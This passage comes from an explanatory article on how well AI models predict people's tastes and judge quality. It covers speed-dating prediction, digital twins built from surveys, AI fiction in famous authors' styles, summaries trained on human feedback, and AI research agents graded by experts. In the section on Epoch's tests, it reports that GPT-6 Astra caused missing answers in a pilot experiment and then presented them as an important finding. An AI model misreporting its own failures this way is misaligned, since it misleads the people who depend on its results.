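| Particular attraction to one partner | 31–36% | About 0% |
| Measurement error | 27–32% | None |

The program could predict to some extent who would be popular and who would be hard to please, but not which pairs would be attracted to each other. Most of its predictions about the attraction within specific pairs were slightly less accurate than assuming that every pair was average. A program trained on the 2005 events did no better on the 2007 ones.

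The joke algorithm may also have succeeded largely by predicting popularity, but it had the advantage of using each person's ratings of four other jokes, while the dating program had no ratings of other dates. A dating app with a long record of whom its users like might therefore do better than a questionnaire.

The dataset may also have been too small to reveal compatibility. The 2005 sample covered only 958 dates, but with 181 facts about each man and 181 about each woman, there were 32,761 ways to pair one of his traits with one of hers. If attraction depends on many such combinations, each with a tiny effect, the researchers would need many thousands of participants to find them. Their method found combinations that mattered in simulated data, so it would probably have detected a few strong ones. The researchers also suggest that attraction may arise from the meeting itself, in which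 case no questionnaire completed beforehand could predict it.

Reports that the students made just after each date could explain between 16% and 29% of particular attraction. The best predictor was a feeling of chemistry, which is so close to desire that it hardly counts as a prediction. Nobody asked the students, their friends or a matchmaker to predict attraction before the dates, so the reports show only that people gained information by meeting. Other research suggests that the students might have predicted badly, because the qualities people say they want only weakly match those that attract them in person.

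Four minutes is also very short. *Predicting Romantic Interest during Early Relationship Development* (Eastwick, Joel and colleagues, 2021) studied what happens later by having 208 single people report on 1,065 potential partners over seven months.

### Models that imitate one person

Aridor, Kluver and colleagues (2022), in *The Economics of Recommender Systems*, asked users of the film recommendation site MovieLens about films they hadn't seen. Recommendations changed the users' expectations and made them less uncertain, which affected what they watched. The users evidently thought that the recommendations reflected something about their taste that they didn't know themselves, although this doesn't show that the site's predictions were better than theirs.

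Surveys allow a more direct comparison between an algorithm and the person it predicts, because researchers can ask people the same question twice. In *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, Park, Zou and colleagues (2024) had an AI interview 1,052 Americans for about two hours each about their lives and opinions. They then gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer the General Social Survey, a long-running American survey of attitudes and behaviour, as that person would. The model gave the same answer as the person 69% of the time. When people took the survey again two weeks later, they repeated their own answers 81% of the time. The researchers divided the first figure by the second to get a "normalised accuracy" of 0.85.

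A later version of the paper used a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5, and also gave it people's answers to other survey questions. The last column below shows each figure divided by people's agreement with themselves.

| What the model received | Answers that matched the person's | Normalised accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% | 0.76 |
| Interview | 69.4% | 0.87 |
| Interview and survey answers | 72.8% | 0.92 |
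| The same, with a smaller model trained on participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.95 |
| The person's own answers two weeks apart | 79.5% | 1 |

With the interview alone, the newer model scored only about half a point higher than the original one. More information about the person seems to have helped more than a better model did, though the two versions aren't strictly comparable because people's consistency in their own answers also differs between them. The interviews contained the answers to about one in ten survey questions and some basis for inferring the answers to about another four in ten. For example, if someone says she is a full-time student, the model can infer that she probably doesn't have a supervisor at work.

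Adding interview and survey answers did not help the model predict what people would do with money. Participants played five games in which they could share, trust or cooperate for real payments. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.27 with only demographic facts and 0.29 with the interview and survey answers. Guessing the average choice for everyone gave an error of 0.28, while people's own choices differed by 0.21 when they played again. The model overestimated how much people would behave like players who care only about their earnings. What people tell an interviewer about their values may not show how they act when money is at stake.

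### New questions for the same people

Models that imitate individuals, often called digital twins, do much worse on less familiar questions. *Twin-2K-500* (2025) built twins of over 2,000 Americans from their answers to more than 500 questions, and reported that the twins matched people's answers 87% as well as people matched their own when asked again. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people to take part in 19 new studies, which measured 164 outcomes on subjects such as privacy, luxury goods and hiring algorithms.

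They measured the average gap between the twin's answer and the person's as a fraction of the scale's range, and defined accuracy as 1 minus that fraction. If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 0.83. They also calculated the correlation between twins' and people's answers to each question.

| What the model received | Accuracy | Correlation across people |
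|---|---|---|
| No model, random answers | 0.629 | 0.00 |
| Nothing about the person | 0.734 | 0.08 |
| 14 demographic facts | 0.746 | 0.15 |
| Answers to more than 500 questions | 0.748 | 0.20 |

The twins' accuracy of 75% is only slightly higher than the 73% scored by a model that knows nothing about the person, and random answers score 63%. The twins' extra knowledge of each person gave no significant gain in accuracy over 14 demographic facts. It did raise the correlation, but only to 0.20, which is still low.

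Park and colleagues' 2024 paper reported much higher correlations, partly because it calculated them across the questions that one person answered. If nearly everyone rates holidays at about 9 and tax returns at about 2, a model that always answers 9 and 2 will have a high correlation with each person's answers, even though its answers don't show who likes holidays more than other people do. *Psychometric Comparability of LLM-Based Digital Twins* (2026) therefore measures correlations across questions and across people separately.

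The later version of Park and colleagues' paper responds to this criticism by testing whether the model imitates the individual or just a typical person. It compares the model's answers with the person's own and with those of a second model that had no information about the person. With only demographic facts, the first model matched the second 75% of the time and the person 61% of the time. With the person's interview and survey answers, it matched the second model 64% of the time and the person 73% of the time. The interview and survey answers therefore gave the model information about individuals that stereotypes couldn't supply.

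The difference between the two sets of results probably depends on how close the new questions are to the information the model already has. A long interview about someone's life and politics helps a model predict her answers to a social survey, but it may be of little use in predicting how she would react to an unfamiliar hiring algorithm. In Cunningham's terms, the question about the algorithm is further from the span of the model's experience of that person. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) argues that every digital twin loses information, since no set of inputs captures a person completely.

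### How consistently people answer

Normalised accuracy can exceed 1, because people's answers contain noise and a model could in principle predict someone's next answer better than her previous answer does. A score of 0.95 therefore doesn't mean that a model has achieved 95% of what is possible. Suppose someone answers yes to a question 88.4% of the time and no otherwise, depending on her mood. Two of her answers will agree with probability 0.884² + 0.116² = 0.795, which matches the average in Park and colleagues' survey. A model that always answered yes would be right 88.4% of the time, for a normalised accuracy of 0.884 / 0.795 = 1.11.

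The survey's questions had an average of 3.7 possible answers, so its real limit could be higher or lower than 88.4%. People may also remember what they said two weeks earlier, which would make them look more consistent than they are. The benchmark shows how much of a model's error might come from people's inconsistency, but a model could score above it.

A model can also score high with little information about the individual, since demographic facts alone gave a normalised accuracy of 0.76. The interview and survey answers closed about 65% of the gap between that score and people's agreement with themselves, and training the smaller model on participants' answers closed about 77%.

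No model in these studies predicted people's answers better than their own answers on another occasion did. The studies don't show whether a model predicts better than a friend or spouse would, because the researchers didn't ask anyone's spouse to complete the survey on their behalf. A spouse might be worse than the model at predicting answers to political questions the couple never discuss, but better at predicting how the person would share money.

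Some inconsistency reflects a real change of mind rather than noise. If a woman changes her mind between two surveys, her new answer is the correct one, but a model that has only her old interview will still predict her old answer.

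## Judging writing and research, where experts set the standard

A joke only has to amuse the person who hears it, but a short story or a research paper usually has to satisfy experts in the field. This makes it hard to test whether AI can write or do research as well as those experts, because they also judge the results.

### Experts as competitors and judges

When experts set the standard, part of any human advantage may come from the test itself. Suppose a researcher spends a year on a question and then grades an AI's attempt at it. If she marks the AI down for using a different method from hers, it can get full marks only by copying her method. Experts learn from one another what good work looks like, so they can favour the field's usual style without meaning to, even if another style would be just as good.

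In a blind assessment, the judges aren't told who produced the work, so they can't mark it down for being labelled "AI". But they may still share the human competitors' tastes, and they may recognise an AI's style.

Researchers can also test whether experts share a standard by checking whether they agree with one another. In 2014 and 2021, NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, had two committees assess the same papers. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) reports that the committees disagreed on about a quarter of their decisions, and that a second committee would have rejected about half of the papers the first accepted.

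Suppose each committee accepts 250 of 1,000 papers, and 125 papers are on both lists. The committees agree on 75% of the papers, but so would a committee that rejected everything. Researchers therefore often use a measure called kappa, which allows for chance:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two committees that each accepted 250 papers at random would agree 62.5% of the time. Kappa for the real committees in this example is therefore (0.75 − 0.625) / (1 − 0.625), or 0.33. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1, and a committee that rejected everything would score 0.

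A high kappa shows that experts apply the same standard, but they could all be following the same fashion. That may not matter for fiction, where readers' opinions define success. It matters more for research, because a paper's claims can be false even if every reviewer likes them.

### Fiction in the style of famous authors

*Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared AI models with 28 writers from leading American Master of Fine Arts programmes in creative writing. The writers and the models received the same instructions and wrote passages of up to 450 words in the styles of 50 celebrated authors, including Margaret Atwood and Han Kang. The instructions contained 20 sample passages, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the new passage. The writers earned $75 per passage and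 could take as long as they liked.

The same 28 writers then served as expert judges but never judged their own work. Another 516 judges were college graduates recruited online. Each judge saw a human passage and an AI passage in random order, without labels, and chose the better-written one. In a separate task, they also saw the author's original passage and chose which of the other two better captured its style.

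In the first stage, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro worked from the instructions alone. For the second stage, the researchers chose 30 living authors and trained a separate copy of GPT-4o on each author's complete works. They divided the books into short passages, had GPT-4o describe what happened in each one, and trained each copy to write the passages from the descriptions. The training data excluded the original passages that the test was based on.

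| Judges and question | Chose AI working from instructions | Chose AI trained on the author's works |
|---|---|---|
| MFA writers, style | 29% | 74% |
| MFA writers, quality | 27% | 58% |
| College graduates, style | 51% | 80% |
| College graduates, quality | 57% | 70% |

The percentages in the first column come from the paper's odds ratios, which can make the preferences look stronger than they were. For example, the odds ratio for the writers' choices on style after training is 8.16, but the writers favoured the AI passage by nearly three to one. They chose it 74% of the time, so the odds of their choosing it were 0.74/0.26, or 2.85. The paper divides this by the odds of choosing the human passage, 0.26/0.74, which squares it.

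Before the extra training, the expert judges preferred human writing by a similar margin. Afterwards, they thought the AI captured the authors' styles much better than the human writers did and wrote slightly better overall. The lead on quality is uncertain, since the data are compatible with the experts choosing the AI from 52% to 63% of the time.

The experts mostly agreed about which passage in a pair was better, with a kappa on quality of 0.67, up from 0.41 before the training. Their 58% preference must therefore reflect many pairs that the AI clearly won and many that it clearly lost, rather than an inability to tell the passages apart. The graduates' kappa was only 0.08 before the training and 0.12 after it. Their votes show which passages were more popular, but they agreed too little to provide a standard of quality.

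### Why the change in preference matters

Training the AI on an author's books changed the experts' preference, which suggests that the models had lacked something the books supplied, and that the experts were not simply defining good writing as the kind that people like themselves produce. An author's books record thousands of her choices about words and rhythm, so training on them turns some of her intuitive knowledge into data. According to the theory, this will shrink people's advantage. The training also makes the model more specialised, because it can imitate one excellent writer instead of drawing on all its training data.

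Before the extra training, the graduates already thought the AI wrote better, while the experts strongly disagreed. One possible reason is that developers train chatbots partly on answers written by paid raters. Cunningham points out that this teaches a model to predict what those raters would write, and may make it worse at using specialised knowledge. A style that suits the raters could also suit the average graduate but irritate a novelist.

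The experts' preference may also have changed because the blinding failed in the first stage. Pangram, a program that detects AI writing, flagged 97% of the AI passages written from instructions alone but only 3% of those written after training on an author's works. In the first stage, experts were less likely to choose passages that Pangram rated as more likely to be AI-generated. They may have recognised these passages as AI-generated and marked them down for that, or they may have disliked the same features that Pangram detected. Clichés accounted for about 16% of the relationship between Pangram's scores and the experts' choices. The training removed most of these signs of AI writing, so the change of preference may exaggerate how much the writing improved.

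The AI also had an advantage in the second stage because it had trained on an author's complete works, while the human writers received 20 sample passages. A writer who had spent months studying the author might have done better. But Chakrabarty and colleagues found that the AI did about as well for authors with few books as for those with many, so it didn't need an especially large body of work.

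The judges never had to choose between an AI passage and the author's own, so the study doesn't show that an AI can write better than Margaret Atwood. It also doesn't show that an AI can write a good novel, and the researchers acknowledge that the models could not yet keep a plot coherent over thousands of words by themselves. The second stage tested only 30 AI passages, one for each author.

### Summaries that people preferred

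Learning from an author's books teaches a model how she writes, but a model can also learn from readers' opinions. In *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), Stiennon and colleagues started with a model trained on summaries of posts from the discussion site Reddit. They improved it in three steps, which they could repeat:

1. People compared pairs of summaries of the same post and chose the better one.
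2. A second model, called a reward model, learned to score summaries so that the scores predicted people's choices. If one summary scores 0.85 higher than another, for example, the model predicts that people will choose it 70% of the time, because the natural logarithm of 0.7/0.3 is 0.85.
3. The original model practised writing summaries that the reward model scored highly.

Cunningham reports that people preferred the resulting summaries to human ones about 70% of the time. The ratings let the model use people's tacit knowledge, since people can recognise a better summary than they could write.

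But the human summarisers may have been attempting a different task. The raters had explicit criteria, and as far as Cunningham could tell, the human summarisers had no incentive to meet them. A Reddit user may summarise her own post to get a laugh or persuade people to read it, while the model was trained to produce what the raters wanted. The fiction study was fairer in this respect, since the writers and the models had the same instructions.

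### Ordinary work at a research group

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) reports how six models did on tasks from Epoch AI, a research group that studies progress in AI. No model met the standard Epoch expects of its employees on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two were about equal on Epoch's index of benchmark results. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, relied on their first attempts and had trouble identifying the most important findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

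An earlier round of tests shows more clearly what such scores mean. In October, Epoch gave six models 11 tasks, including designing graphics, writing short research reports and planning experiments (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Each model had its own workspace, about as much background information as a new employee would receive, and one attempt at each task without human help.

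The two leading models in that round, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, met 65% of the criteria that Epoch would apply to an employee's work. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that the models may have met mostly the easier criteria, so the score doesn't mean they were 65% of the way to doing the job. Epoch would have rejected or revised every piece if an employee had submitted it.

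Some of the failures had little to do with taste. When GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models, it set their text limit so low that 22% of the runs produced no answer. It then presented the missing answers as an important finding about what the models could do, which is a mistake by any scientific standard. In another task, Fable 5.1 saw many examples of Epoch's graphics but produced a cluttered chart, while one of Epoch's designers made a simple one. Here, the preference for the designer's chart may partly reflect Epoch's own style.

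The choice of tasks also affects how bad the results look for AI. Epoch removed a basic chart-making task from the October tests because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart on the first try. If researchers keep removing tasks that models can do, they will keep finding that models fail the rest. A model may also be useful without meeting an employee's standard. In November, two Claude models did as well as a contractor at analysing a data centre.

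The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports on a test of AI on freelance projects, such as architecture and animation, in which the standard for each project is one paid professional's work. Human evaluators compare the AI's work with the professional's. When the test first came out, the best AI agent matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. Fable 5 later did so on 15.8%.

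The professional in this test can't fail, because her own work sets the standard. To interpret Fable 5's score, we would need to know how often a second professional would match the first. If the second matched the first on only half the projects, Fable 5's success rate would be nearly a third of a human's, rather than less than a sixth.

### Research graded by people who had already done it

Kirgis and colleagues tested AI on longer research projects by using questions from two unpublished papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS. One question was how to control the personas that language models adopt, and the other was how to detect when new data differ from the data that a model for analysing tables normally handles. An agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days for each project, $3,000 to spend on AI use, and additional computing power for experiments. The researchers who wrote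 the papers then graded its work as they would a conference submission.

They rejected both papers. On a scale from 1 to 6, the paper on personas scored 2 and the paper on tables scored 1. A repeat of the second project with GPT-5.6 Sol had many of the same problems.

The agents could do the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, fixed faulty computing environments and produced complete papers with almost no human help. Their first hypotheses were reasonable and resembled the original authors' early ideas, but they tested them on small or artificial datasets and abandoned them too soon. In the personas project, the agent planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. David Africa, one of the graders, observed that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". Each agent left more than half of its AI budget unspent.

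The grading was not blind, so the authors may have been biased against the AI or in favour of their own methods. But bias can't explain all the criticism. In the project on tables, the agent tried a few signals without success and concluded that no signal of that kind could work, which doesn't follow. Both papers also exceeded NeurIPS's page limit, so the conference would have rejected them without review. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of them are known for doubting that AI will soon improve itself without limit. They have published the expert reviews so others can check their interpretation.

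The experiment also had no human comparison group. The original authors had spent months on their papers, and nobody gave other researchers the same question, budget and six days. The results therefore show that the agents fell well short of a conference's standard, but not how much better people would have done under the same conditions.

A test with a measurable outcome supports the graders' view that the AI's shortcomings were real. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which models tried to invent a technique for training AI. Using performance rather than expert taste, the researchers compared the results with a recent human method that the models had never seen. The best attempt achieved only 15% of the human method's improvement in performance, despite experiments costing thousands of dollars.

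The experience model may explain why the agents started well and then got stuck. Published papers contain many good hypotheses, but they rarely describe the times when researchers decided that a result was too weak and started again. A model trained on papers would have few examples of that decision. This resembles the selective labels problem, because the published record leaves out most abandoned projects.

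### Whether AI can judge quality

An AI that could reliably recognise good research would be useful for training other models, as the reward model was for summaries. Kirgis and colleagues had their agents get AI reviews of each draft. The internal reviewer, a separate AI agent that saw only the finished paper, never recommended acceptance in fifteen rounds of revision. It also raised many of the same criticisms as the human graders.

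However, the AI reviews listed the most serious criticisms alongside many minor ones, and the agents treated them all as similarly important. They added caveats and narrowed their claims instead of redesigning their experiments. The internal reviewer was also too lenient. It mostly rated the papers "Weak Reject", while the human graders rated them "Reject" and "Strong Reject". A separate tool, the Stanford Agentic Reviewer, recommended accepting early drafts, and the agents gave this too much weight.

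The internal reviewer's verdicts agreed with the experts', but both papers were bad. As Kirgis and colleagues point out, a reviewer that rejected every paper would have agreed with the experts too. A proper test would include good papers as well as bad ones, and compare the AI's agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another.

The NeurIPS experiments suggest a benchmark for models that predict a reviewer's scores. About half of the variation in review scores was subjective. If the other half reflects a shared view of quality, two reviewers' scores will have a correlation of 0.5, so a model whose predictions had the same correlation with a reviewer's scores would match a second human reviewer. As with the average ratings of jokes, a model that had learned only the shared view could do better, with a correlation of √0.5, or about 0.71.

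AI ratings have worked well for training models to write summaries. Cunningham cites a 2023 study by Lee and colleagues in which people preferred a model's summaries to human ones 80% of the time when the model had trained on human ratings, and 79% of the time when it had trained on AI ratings. But a reader can quickly check a short summary against the original text. A research paper is harder to judge, because its worth depends on whether its experiments could have answered the question and on what other researchers already know.

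Hong found that models preferred their own output to better human work. If developers used such a model as the judge in training, it could reward the faults it shared with the model it was judging. Hiding who wrote each piece might not help, because the judge could still favour familiar features of the text. Developers could test for this bias by giving the judge pairs of human and AI work that experts had already compared without being told which was which, such as the passages in the fiction study. If the judge chose the AI passage much more often than the experts did, its ratings would be unsafe to train on, even if they were consistent.
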